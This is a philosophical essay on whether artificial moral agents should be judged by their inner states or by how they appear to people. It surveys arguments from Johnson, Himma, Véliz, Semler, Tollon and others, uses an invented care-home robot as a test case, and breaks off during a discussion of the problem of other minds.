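# Judging artificial moral agents by how they appear to people or by what is inside them

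## What is being judged, and from which standpoint

An artificial moral agent is a robot or computer program whose own actions people can judge right or wrong, in addition to judging the actions of those who built it or use it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether such agents could exist. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, review that debate and find that the reasons for it have changed. It seems to have begun mostly as a chance to try out philosophical theories on a new kind of object. How to regard machines that run without constant human direction became a practical question when they came into use in transport, healthcare, finance and the military. Torrance (2011), in *Machine Ethics and the Idea of a More-Than-Human Moral World*, divides the wider field of machine ethics into a practical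 branch, which tries to build machines such as ethically responsive care robots, and a philosophical branch, which asks what moral agency is and what moral status a machine could have.

Any verdict on a robot's moral agency needs a reference point. Two people may agree on every movement a robot made and still disagree about whether it did wrong, because one considers its beliefs and reasons while the other considers how it appears to the people around it. On an internalist account, a robot is a moral agent only if it has certain inner states or capacities. (This is unrelated to "internalism" about moral motivation, the thesis that moral judgements carry a motive with them.) On an anthropocentric account, ascriptions of moral agency should rest on how the robot appears to the humans who interact with it. Two rival accounts adopt neither standard. Functionalists hold that moral agency consists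 in observable patterns of interaction and adaptation, whatever produces them. Defenders of a practice-based account instead ask whether to include a machine in practices such as blaming and asking for reasons.

### Agents, patients and speed bumps

Philosophers usually explain moral agency by starting from plain agency. On the standard account, which Brey (2014) sets out in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, an agent performs actions, and an action is behaviour that arises from intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and fears, which are directed at something beyond themselves. John performs an action when he drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes the milk will help. If he blinks because sand gets into his eye, the blink has only a physical cause and is mere behaviour. An agent is a moral agent when moral considerations guide what it intends and does, as when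 someone finds a wallet, thinks about what would be right, and takes it to the police. Brey adds that others expect a moral agent to meet moral standards (they believe it should, not necessarily that it will) and that it is responsible for what it does. On this account, only rational adult humans qualify. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, point out that a bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts on purpose but doesn't deserve blame for theft.

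Brey's version is a fair report of ordinary philosophical usage, but it is a poor starting point for an argument about robots because it includes beliefs and desires in the meaning of "agent" and so assumes the internalist's conclusion. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define a moral agent more broadly, as an entity that can perform actions for good or evil, whether or not it has free will or mental states. They accept that animals and organisations then count as moral agents too. The definition at the head of this section is neutral between the two sides. It requires only that the actions be the machine's own, and most of the dispute is about what "own" means.

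The word excludes only mere causal influence. The sociologist Bruno Latour noticed that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same moral rule about safe driving, and he concluded, on Brey's account, that artefacts can be moral agents as people can. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion by comparing the speed bump with a pothole. Both slow traffic, but a designer gave the bump a function directed at cars, so one can cite a reason for the slowing as well as a cause. Powers and Johnson therefore count the bump, but not the pothole, as an agent, while leaving moral responsibility with the humans who gave the bump its function.

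Brey accepts that artifacts such as speed bumps influence conduct, but he does not call them agents. He judges concepts by their usefulness. A good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else that is important, and calling a speed bump an agent hides the differences between it and a person. He calls such things "moral factors" instead. A seat-belt warning is a moral factor because it pushes the driver towards better conduct. So is a computer network that hands out extra bandwidth at random, because this is unjust to its users even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Brey's term seems better because a speed bump changes conduct but does not act, and if influence were enough for agency, the word "agent" would no longer distinguish a care robot from a lawnmower.

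A moral patient, as distinct from a moral agent, is a being that others can wrong. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial agents and the expanding ethical circle*, speaks of moral "producers" and "recipients" and stresses that these are roles one individual can fill at the same time. An earthquake victim who pulls other victims from the rubble is both. A being can also fill only one role, and many people would say that the bear is a patient but not an agent. Formosa and colleagues suggest that machines might one day reverse the pattern. They hold that patiency requires consciousness but that a limited form of moral agency may not, so a machine could do wrong even though nobody could wrong it. Some ethical theories rule out this separation because they hold that moral agency is what earns a being moral consideration. Behdadi and Munthe decline to assume any such theory. Their caution is sensible,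 since sympathy for a robot that someone has kicked is little evidence that the robot could itself do wrong. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, an article for general readers, Torrance asks separately whether a robot needs a mind to be a producer of moral action and whether it needs one to be a "consumer".

That leaves moral responsibility, which means being a proper target of praise and blame, or of reward and punishment. Brey treats it as a corollary of moral agency. Floridi and Sanders separate the two, which is possible because one can think that a robot's act was wrong and also that blaming the robot makes no sense, for example because it cannot feel shame or remorse. Behdadi and Munthe find authors who think that responsibility may require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, but that moral agency does not. Others think that an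 agent nobody could hold responsible is not a moral agent. The definition of an artificial moral agent rightly leaves this question open.

### Truth, evidence and treatment

Even people who agree on the definition can talk past one another, because someone who asks "Is this robot a moral agent?" may want to know what would make the claim true, what would be evidence for it, or what would justify treating the robot as a moral agent. People have little trouble separating these questions in a criminal court. Whether the accused did it is a different matter from how strong the testimony is, and a jury can acquit for lack of proof without finding that the accused is innocent.

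The question that has dominated the literature, as Behdadi and Munthe formulate it, is which conditions are necessary and sufficient for artificial moral agency. This is a question about what is true of the robot, and internalists answer it by naming inner states. A more radical disagreement is possible over whether there is any fact about the robot to discover. Torrance, in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, contrasts a "realist", for whom moral status is an objective property of a being, with a "social relationist", who denies that there are such objective properties. He is mainly concerned with patiency, but disputes about agency divide in the same way.

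Nobody can observe another's mental states directly, so everyone relies on conduct and speech to judge what other people think and feel. Floridi and Sanders conclude that moral agency should not require mental states and should be defined by observable features instead. The philosopher Linda Johansson, whose argument Behdadi and Munthe discuss, allows that moral agency may require desires and beliefs and perhaps consciousness. She proposes regarding something as having these states if it shows the features that people normally take as signs of them. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, she leaves the concept of moral agency unchanged and only gives advice about evidence. Behdadi and Munthe observe that this advice has several readings. She could mean that consciousness is distinct from its outward signs but only the signs matter in practice, or that consciousness is nothing beyond the signs, or she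 could be suspending judgement about its nature. They favour the last reading because it commits her to the least.

A reason for treating a robot in a certain way may not depend on what the robot is. *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) finds such a reason in the work of David Levy, a writer on relationships between people and robots: an adult who hits a robot teaches children that this is how to treat people. The argument is equally strong whether or not the robot feels anything. That example concerns patiency, but similar reasons can apply to agency. A care home might insist that its robots give reasons for their decisions because this helps staff catch mistakes, even if the manager has no view on whether the robots really have reasons. Conversely, someone persuaded that a robot is a moral agent could still want the law to pursue only its manufacturer. Behdadi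 and Munthe want the debate to focus on how to treat such robots and to stop searching for the conditions for moral agency.

The separation matters most for the claim that people experience a robot as a moral agent. If their experience is supposed to make the robot a moral agent, then its agency depends on who is observing it, and a defender has to explain why that is acceptable. If the experience is only evidence of agency, the obvious worry is that appearances can mislead, and we need to know how often they do. If the experience is a reason for treating the robot as an agent, the worry is about consequences, such as manufacturers escaping blame because people blame a robot that sounds contrite. An objection that defeats one of these claims may not affect the others.

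### Three meanings of "anthropocentric"

The word "anthropocentric" needs the same care, because writers have applied it to both sides of the debate, once as praise and once as criticism.

Coeckelbergh described his approach to the ethics of personal robots as "self-consciously anthropocentric instead of robocentric". He meant that inquiry should begin with how robots appear to people and what they do to people, and should leave aside what is "really" in a robot's mind. People talk to some robots as if they had feelings. He says existing robots have none, but he considers the talk ethically important in its own right. He denies that this approach is behaviourism, because it emphasises the human's experience rather than the robot's movements. He also declines to argue against behaviourism, because he takes no position on robot minds. Using human experience as the reference point does not imply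 anything about whether humans are superior to anything else, or about whose interests count.

Floridi and Sanders think that the usual criteria for moral agency are based too closely on adult humans. Behdadi and Munthe explain that a human moral agent can be described in more or less detail, and that a very detailed description will yield conditions only a human is likely to meet. Mylius, in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, uses the term "descriptive anthropocentrism by extrapolation" for the general pattern of taking concepts developed in studying humans and making them universal. Criteria formed this way can more plainly be called "human-modelled". Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a summary of her book on psychological concepts, points out that people may well learn what a mind is from the human case, but it does not follow that the human case sets the standard for what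 counts as a real instance.

In environmental ethics, "anthropocentrism" usually means giving priority to human interests, a view one could call "human-first". Battaglia (2026), in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, provisionally defines it as the view that only human interests matter morally, and that other interests matter only if they affect humans. She observes that environmental ethicists commonly criticize anthropocentrism as a moral limitation, while the European approach to AI ethics reaffirms it as a commitment to human rights and values in response to opaque and biased algorithms.

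An internalist can use humans as the model for moral agency and still hold a position as far as possible from Coeckelbergh's. Deborah Johnson, writing in 2006, requires that a moral agent's behaviour come from its own beliefs, desires and other intentional states, and Kenneth Himma requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral concepts, with consciousness underlying both. These conditions describe a competent adult, as Floridi and Sanders say with some justification. But neither set of conditions refers to an observer, so whether a robot meets them doesn't depend on how people respond to it, or on whether anyone is present. Internalism doesn't require human-modelled criteria either, since an internalist could specify inner states in a way that fits animals or machines just as well. The anthropocentric account may not entirely avoid the human model. One of the features Coeckelbergh wants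 studied is whether a robot's face looks human, and if people respond most readily to what resembles them, the adult human becomes the standard again through observers' reactions.

Torrance's *Artificial agents and the expanding ethical circle* sorts views about machine ethics into four perspectives, which differ in the place they give to humanity among natural and designed things. The anthropocentric perspective puts humanity at the centre of ethics. Torrance's example is Kant, who held that people have no direct duties to animals and that apparent duties to them are indirect duties to humanity. The infocentric perspective ties morality to information. That can mean that moral thinking is primarily intellectual rather than emotional, or, in the more modern version that Luciano Floridi defends, that information is a key determinant of moral value. The biocentric perspective centres on living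 things, and the ecocentric perspective on the natural environment as a whole. Torrance sees obvious tensions between the infocentric perspective and the biocentric and ecocentric ones, but notes that all three challenge the privileged position of human beings.

In Torrance's scheme, "anthropocentric" is close to "human-first", and its opposites are views about who or what else belongs in the moral community. For Coeckelbergh, the opposite was "robocentric", and the contrast was about where to look. An internalist might believe that a computer could some day have real beliefs and act on moral reasons, because believing and reasoning are at bottom ways of processing information. Torrance's scheme would class this position as infocentric, and so as opposed to anthropocentrism. Floridi and Sanders could still object that its criteria are modelled on humans, and Coeckelbergh would call the same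 position robocentric.

### One refusal and three robots

An invented example helps compare the two main standpoints. A care home resident has fallen in her room. She thinks she is unhurt and asks the home's robot not to tell the nurse. The robot refuses, explaining that a fall can cause injuries that show only later. It says it will tell only the nurse and apologises for going against her wishes.

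Suppose three robots could each have given this reply, word for word and in the same tone. Robot A retrieves it from a stored table that pairs requests with answers. Robot B computes it from representations of the resident's safety and her privacy, which it weighs against each other. Robot C is a trained network, and nobody knows how it arrives at its replies. The three are equal in moral performance, which means producing the morally appropriate output by whatever route. Moral competence also requires producing that output because of the considerations that make it appropriate, here the risk to the resident and her claim to privacy.

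An internalist will say that robot A is not a moral agent, that robot B is at most a candidate, and that nobody can judge robot C without knowing what goes on inside it. A defender of the anthropocentric account will say that the three robots appear the same to the resident, so she may ascribe to all of them any moral agency she may properly ascribe to one.

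## The internalist account: what a moral agent must have inside

An internalist who denies that robot A is a moral agent has to say what it lacks. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes her answer from the standard account of action. In her version, behaviour is an action, and so open to moral judgement, when it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states about the world. One of them must be an intending to act, and together they form a reason for acting.
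2. There is an outward, bodily event: the agent moves or does something.
3. The internal state causes that event.
4. The event has an effect beyond the agent.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it helps or harms.

The refusal in the care home meets most of these easily. States of the robot's circuits make its loudspeaker produce the words, and the resident loses a secret she wanted to keep. Johnson accepts that computers in general can meet most of them too, and gives the example of a signal that turns off a life-support machine. She denies only that a computer has the right internal state. She thinks calling its states beliefs and desires stretches the word "mental" so far that it no longer helps us understand moral agency. Even if that use of the word could be justified, in her view, a computer would still lack an intending to act.

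Johnson puts most weight on the intending because she locates freedom there. Suppose John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun at hand. John picks it up and fires, and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are identical, so the difference must lie in the intending that only John formed, and he formed it freely. Johnson admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality would make no sense without it. Some computer programs also behave in ways that are not fully determined, but she replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the morally relevant respect.

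That reply cannot support Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. If we cannot know that a machine's indeterminism is like ours, we also cannot know that it is different. Behdadi and Munthe add that she seems to assume a disputed theory of free will, on which nothing that came before determines a free choice, and that the usual objections to this theory would then cast doubt on human moral agency too. The case of John and Jack illustrates one objection. If nothing in John's beliefs and desires explains why he fired and Jack did not, then reasons cannot explain the very choice that John made freely. These objections do not affect the more ordinary part of Johnson's account, which requires that an agent have a reason of its own and that this reason cause what it does.

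Her list is also too broad. A toddler who bites his sister to get her toy has a belief, a desire and apparently an intention, and he hurts someone. Yet few people would call him a moral agent, because he does not know that biting is wrong. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, observes that dogs perform acts but only people can deliberate on reasons. He adds the missing conditions, holding that something is a moral agent if and only if it is an agent, can choose freely, can deliberate about what it ought to do, and can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

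"Paradigm cases" are clear cases, so the definition does not require moral wisdom. Understanding is the demanding requirement. Robot A correctly applies a rule about reporting falls but understands nothing. Himma thinks that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. But as Behdadi and Munthe note, he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious, so his definition does not exclude any machine merely for being a machine.

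### Feeling, blame and the right reasons

Neither list mentions feeling, so it takes a further argument to bring it in. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers one. In the philosophy of mind a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no inner experience. It screams and pulls its hand off the hot stove, but nothing hurts. A moral zombie, in Véliz's adaptation, behaves just as a moral agent would and feels no moral emotion. She regards algorithms as functional zombies of this kind, and argues roughly as follows:

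1. A moral agent must be autonomous and accountable.
2. Both require moral understanding, without which nobody can value anything or act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being with first-hand experience of pleasure and pain can have that understanding.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz says that to an algorithm, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. That is a fair description of robot B, which can rank the resident's safety above her privacy without either mattering to it.

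The premise about first-hand experience is the one most open to challenge, because people recognise the wrongness of harms they have never felt and never could feel. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of an octopus. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand that causing it is wrong, and why. Semler infers that this understanding does not come from our own experience. Véliz's answer is that an agent need not have felt every kind of pain, so long as it has some sense of what pleasure and pain are. This answers the example, since everyone who worries about octopuses has felt pain. But Véliz still has to explain what people learn from feeling pain that they could not learn in another way, and how that helps them understand the wrongness of hurting an octopus.

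A second argument is that a moral agent must be something people can hold responsible through praise and blame. Praise and blame work through pride, shame and remorse, so there is no point in directing them at a being that cannot feel these emotions. A machine that feels nothing is therefore not a moral agent. Himma similarly suggests that praising or censuring something that is not conscious seems irrational.

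The premise that blame without feeling has no point is weak, because it confuses what someone deserves with what blaming them would achieve. People still blame a dictator after his death, when he can no longer feel remorse, and they aren't confused. But he could feel remorse once, so the case shows only that blame need not affect its target, not that something that never felt anything could deserve it. Semler draws the same distinction for praise. If the purpose of praise is to make someone happy, it is out of place with a being that has no feelings, but the being can still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because helping was right. She concedes that this will not persuade philosophers such as P. F. Strawson, who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss, reject the argument's starting point and hold that a machine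 can do the morally correct thing, and justify it by a sound principle, without being responsible for it. Either way, the argument from blame is better as advice about how to treat machines than as a proof about what they are.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant the machine a perfect record. Their paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) allows that a robot's moral decisions might match a person's in every case, or improve on them. The trouble, on their view, is that the robot could not make those decisions for the right reasons. From the passages that Behdadi and Munthe quote and Semler's summary, the argument comes to this:

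1. Moral agency requires acting for the right reasons, in addition to reaching the right verdicts.
2. Acting for the right reasons requires moral judgement. This in turn requires such things as phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, and the intuitions that people use to test and correct their principles.
3. No artificial intelligence could have these.
4. So no artificial intelligence could be a moral agent.

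The claim that no machine could have these things rests partly on the idea that morality cannot be codified. If no set of rules captures morality, the argument goes, then nobody can program it. Semler replies that this is a difficulty about how engineers write programs and has nothing to do with consciousness. Robot C illustrates her point, because nobody wrote rules for it to follow, so it may not share the limits of rulebooks. Behdadi and Munthe add that assuming without independent support that no machine could have practical wisdom begs the question. Wisdom may consist of dispositions to notice, weigh and respond, and a machine might acquire such dispositions. They grant that the claim about consciousness is harder to dismiss.

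Not everyone accepts the premise about right reasons, either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak view on which the capacity to conform to moral requirements is enough for moral agency, even in someone who obeys the law against stealing only from fear of punishment. On the strong, Kantian view, an agent must be able to act for the sake of the moral law, while an intermediate view also accepts acting on altruistic impulses. Robot A doesn't qualify even on the weak view, because fear of punishment is a reason, and a stored table responds to no reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are therefore right that moral performance is not enough, and an internalist can agree without sharing their doubts about machines or mentioning feeling.

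### The argument from design

Another of Johnson's arguments would exclude a machine from moral agency however rich its inner life. Suppose an army buries a landmine, and years after the war a child steps on it and dies. Johnson denies that the mine behaved autonomously or that it was as morally neutral as a falling rock, even though it went off with no human help and could not have done otherwise. A designer made it to explode under pressure, and soldiers put it in that field. None of them meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

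Johnson uses "intentionality" to mean an artefact's readiness to respond to inputs in particular ways. The designer puts it in and the user sets it to work. Artefacts are therefore "moral entities", and morality should not ignore them the way it ignores rocks, but they act only together with their designers and users. In her view, making an artefact more sophisticated does not change this. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns from each attempt, until neither its designer nor its user knows how it works. It still learns only in the way someone programmed it to. The designer's and user's ignorance shows that they took a risk, but it does not make the program an agent. Johnson also has a practical motive, as she fears that talk of independent machine agency will hide the role of the people who make and deploy the machines,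 and will encourage the belief that technology develops by itself, outside human control.

Powers's *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013) answers by comparing computers with children. Parents supply a child's DNA, which is its hardware and software, and the lessons of its upbringing are like instructions from outside. Both help shape the child's reasons for acting, but nobody concludes that those reasons are really the parents'. Likewise, a computer may never operate independently of its blueprint, but the blueprint may not entirely determine what it does. Behdadi and Munthe conclude more generally that any condition disqualifying machines because somebody designed and programmed them will fail to distinguish them from human beings.

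The comparison is imperfect because parents don't choose what their child will want, whereas an engineer may fix precisely what a program pursues. In 2008, Frances Grodzinsky and her colleagues saw the issue as how far the designer constrains the agent. This is a better criterion than origin because it comes in degrees and also applies to people. The landmine is at the most constrained extreme, and robot A is close to it because whoever compiled its table settled every reply in advance. The developers of robot C settled much less.

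Johnson's argument also combines two claims, and the first can be true without the second. She is surely right that the people who build and deploy a machine share responsibility for what it does, but it doesn't follow that the machine has no reasons of its own. A sergeant who trains a recruit to be cruel shares the blame for the recruit's cruelty, but the recruit is still the one who acts.

Powers calls himself an internalist. To explain how reasons could belong to a computer, he distinguishes external intentional states from internal ones. A warning on a screen is external because its meaning comes from the people who write and read such messages, while an internal state is the computer's own. Suppose a computer kills a man named Jones. Powers thinks we would be tempted to attribute moral agency to it if its representations that Jones stands at certain coordinates and that Jones is to die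 caused the killing, but not if an electrical surge flipped the same switches. He defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient.

The case of the surge shows why causes matter, but not that the computer's representations are its own, since a programmer might have put them all there. Powers is less persuasive on this point. He asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, and answers that he can think of none. But a lack of evidence against a claim is a poor reason to believe it, and the general difficulty of verifying inner states favours neither side.

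He also doesn't do enough to separate internal states from consciousness. He says computers could be moral agents without being conscious, and offers as proof that a book contains intentional content and isn't conscious. But by his own distinction, a book's content is external because it comes from the writer and readers. The example therefore doesn't show that something unconscious could have internal intentional states, which his account of agency requires.

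### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler makes the case more carefully. She imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that can have any capacity except consciousness, and asks whether it could be a moral agent. She refuses to make this easier by loosening the criteria. She defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", which means roughly that it can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, the availability of information for memory and reasoning, but disputes that it needs phenomenal consciousness. She considers four capacities in turn: action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

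On the standard theory, behaviour counts as action when beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these states has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and brings her passport on a trip to Zurich, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. The argument is harder to make for desire, because wanting often does have a feel. Yet Thea can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and want to share her knowledge, without any accompanying sensation. Intending is mostly planning the means to an end, which doesn't have to feel like anything either.

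Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, so their cases establish only that a conscious being can have beliefs and desires it doesn't feel. The case for saying that an unconscious robot could have beliefs also depends on the leading theories of belief. Some of them define a belief as an internal representation, others by the pattern of behaviour it makes sense of, and others by its causal links with perception, other mental states and action. Semler points out that none of them appears to require experience. Someone who denies that an unconscious robot could believe anything therefore needs a different theory of belief.

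Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately. Semler thinks this requires more than simple word use. A thinker who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute, and one with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral norm from a mere convention. Some morally important concepts, such as equality, have no characteristic feel. Pain does, but people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when somebody else is hurt. A robot with only this third-person concept could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

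The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can master the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person who uses a device to identify light frequencies. She could draw most inferences about colours but would not grasp why blue is calming. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of a colour, even though she lacks the experience of seeing it. She could even learn that blue calms people and find out why.

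If the short way home would injure a bystander, an agent that is responsive to moral reasons notices the injury, treats it as counting against that route, and can change its decision because of it. It would also have decided differently if the reasons had been different. People often notice suffering by feeling for the sufferer, but they can also learn of it from someone else. For Semler, it matters that the agent gets the information, not how. Véliz also requires a moral agent to "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes decide well without any such pull, or against it. If we found that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

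Someone who followed a moral rulebook might weigh reasons correctly and still not understand them. Semler adopts Alison Hills's list of the abilities that understanding involves. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also reason in either direction between the explanation and the verdict, and do the same in new but similar cases. These are all reasoning abilities, and none of them obviously requires feeling.

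Against this, Elisa Aaltola points to psychopaths, who can represent what other people feel but do not share the feeling, and concludes that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them bad moral agents, or that broader failures of rational self-control may explain their conduct. Semler also doubts that a little experience of one's own helps people understand others' feelings as much as they think. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness does not thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent the suggestion.

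Semler also considers whether a robot without feelings could have a motive for being good. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and if people sometimes do a thing because it is right, feeling is not the only possible motive. Semler even suggests that an unconscious agent might have more desires on behalf of others than for itself, because getting what it wants for itself would bring it no enjoyment.

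She ends her argument with a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers the victim compensation. She sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. She admits that the argument is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness and the people in her examples are all conscious. She therefore also states a weaker conclusion, that those who require consciousness now have to say which capacity needs it and why.

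Semler's case is strongest on action and responsiveness to reasons, where she can rely on theories that don't mention experience. It is weaker on understanding. The abilities Hills describes are a plausible test of understanding in humans, who have felt pain since infancy, but a defender of Véliz can say that they indicate understanding only in creatures that have felt pain. Semler's demand for an explanation is still reasonable, because the defender has yet to show what feeling would add to the ability to explain why an act is wrong and recognise the same wrong in a new case.

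### Strict and modest verdicts on the three robots

Internalists disagree about whether a moral agent must be conscious. Strict internalists, such as Véliz and Himma, hold that it must. Modest internalists, such as Powers and Semler, hold that it is enough for the right reasons to cause the agent's conduct through the right inner structure, though they disagree about how much structure that takes. Powers requires internal representations that cause harm or benefit, and Semler adds moral concepts and understanding. Johnson does not fit easily into either group. Semler lists her among those who seem to presuppose consciousness, but Johnson's stated conditions concern mental states and freedom, and her argument from design would exclude even a conscious machine.

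Both kinds of internalist deny that robot A is a moral agent. If the resident used the same words after spilling her tea, the robot would give the same speech about hidden injuries from its table. Whoever compiled the table may have considered the danger of a fall, but that makes the danger the compiler's reason, not the robot's. Making the robot conscious would not be enough, since a strict internalist considers consciousness necessary but not sufficient for moral agency.

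Strict and modest internalists disagree about robot B. It would keep quiet about the spilt tea, because nothing would then outweigh the resident's privacy. At least on this narrow matter, it has moral competence as well as moral performance. A strict internalist will say that it still isn't a moral agent if it feels nothing, however well it weighs safety against privacy. A modest internalist will treat it as a candidate, but will ask whether "safety" and "privacy" function in it as general concepts or are just two numbers with labels that only its programmers understand. They will also ask whether it could explain its refusal to a resident who disputed it, or see how a request to hide a missed dose of medicine is similar. If it could do none of this, Semler would presumably class it with the follower of the rulebook.

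In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) applies her criteria to large language models and to systems that learn from rewards. The criteria are modest, but she argues that existing systems of both kinds lack the mental states that intentional action requires, and that they fall far short on responsiveness to moral reasons and on moral understanding. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, so her conclusion applies to the systems of that time. The criteria do not rule out a later machine meeting them.

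Robot C is a trained network of this general sort, and modest internalists cannot yet classify it. In training it may have acquired something close to robot A's table, spread over millions of numerical settings, or it may have come to weigh risk against privacy as robot B does. A modest internalist's verdict depends on which of these happened. Neither answer would settle the main question for a strict internalist, because a network could weigh the resident's safety against her privacy and still feel nothing.

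## Whether anyone can know what is inside

Every internalist verdict on the three robots depends on facts that the resident cannot see. The main argument against internalism starts from this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. Each of us is directly aware only of our own thoughts and feelings, so it is hard to say how we know that anyone else has them. Applied to robots, the argument goes like this:

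1. Internalists say that a robot is a moral agent only if it has certain inner states.
2. Nobody can verify those states in another being.
3. A condition that nobody can verify cannot guide people in deciding what is a moral agent.
4. So inner states should not be a condition of moral agency.

Tollon's *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019) uses the argument against Johnson's requirement of inner mental states. Tollon thinks we should prefer cues anyone can observe to speculation about hidden states, since we judge even people by what they say and do. He adds that Johnson's requirement would also disqualify people, because nobody can verify their mental states either, and that any acceptable theory must count ordinary adults as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders had argued similarly. Coeckelbergh's *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) treats the difficulty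 of verifying mental states as a reason to attend to how robots appear.

### A new concept or a rule for using the old one

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do next. In *Do others mind?*, Tollon (2021) calls for a concept of moral agency that does not mention mental states. His earlier thesis defines an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, operates independently of human control, and can revise the rules by which it works. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral benefit or harm. Tollon accepts that, by this definition, a trained police dog that attacks an innocent person would be a moral agent, although we do not treat dogs as we treat adults.

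Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, proposes judging robots by the same criteria as humans. We decide whether a person is a moral agent by looking at their behaviour and listening to the reasons they give for their judgements, to find out whether they understood the situation. Johansson would do this for robots with a Moral Turing Test. In the original Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Johansson argues that we should hold a robot responsible for its actions if it passes the moral version, because nobody can tell who really understands a moral situation and who merely manipulates symbols. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) also defends a behavioural test of this kind as sufficient for deciding whether an artificial intelligence acts morally.

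Under Johansson's "as if" rule, we regard anything that shows the usual signs of mental states as having them. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this weakens the case for a new concept of moral agency. Floridi and Sanders seem to argue from economy that if we can do without a concept of moral agency that requires consciousness, we should. But with Johansson's rule, people can keep the old concept and still ascribe moral agency as they do now. A reformer therefore has to explain why a practical difficulty in applying a concept should change what it means. Behdadi and Munthe consider one possible explanation, that society will get the full benefit of morally skilled machines only if people really see them as fellow members of the moral world. They reply that a reformer would still have to show why treating the machines "as if" they were members is not enough.

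The difference between the two proposals matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose a care home has treated a robot as a moral agent for a year, and an engineer then discovers that it has none of the mental states that the old concept requires. Johansson's view implies that the staff followed a sensible rule but were mistaken about the robot, while Tollon's implies that they made no mistake, provided that the robot met his conditions. Johansson's view is better in this respect because it lets people learn that they were wrong.

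### Certainty and evidence

The argument from other minds depends on what "verify" means. If it means proving with certainty, which is the standard Tollon mentions, then nobody can verify another person's mental states. But people can use a condition without being certain that it is met. To lie, for example, a speaker has to say something she believes is false. Nobody can observe the belief, yet people often investigate lies by asking what the speaker had read, whom she had talked to and what she stood to gain. Although they sometimes get it wrong, nobody concludes that "lying" should just mean saying something false, which would make every honest mistake a lie.

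If "verify" means finding good evidence, a condition that nobody could verify would be useless in practice, but it is no longer obvious that inner states are unverifiable. The argument depends on using "verify" in one sense to make its second premise true and in the other to make its third premise plausible.

Tollon's claim that internalism would disqualify human beings has a similar flaw. Johnson requires a moral agent to have mental states, but she does not require proof of them. If people have beliefs and intentions, they meet her condition whether or not anyone can verify it. At most, the problem of other minds threatens our knowledge that other people are moral agents. Tollon does not say that inner states are irrelevant, and he grants that a more advanced neuroscience might give us some access to them.

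The argument is stronger if it is limited to robots. Perhaps we have good evidence about people's minds but not about machines'. In that case, an internalist would have a coherent standard that nobody could apply to the cases in dispute.

### Shared brains and copied behaviour

Our evidence about other people includes more than their behaviour. When a colleague burns her hand and cries out, I also know that she has a nervous system like mine, that it developed in much the same way, and that burns hurt me. If I conclude that she is in pain, I am generalising from a single case, since the only mind I know directly is my own. That would be a serious weakness if people differed widely in how they are built. But they do not, so if I alone felt pain, there would have to be some unexplained difference between me and everybody else.

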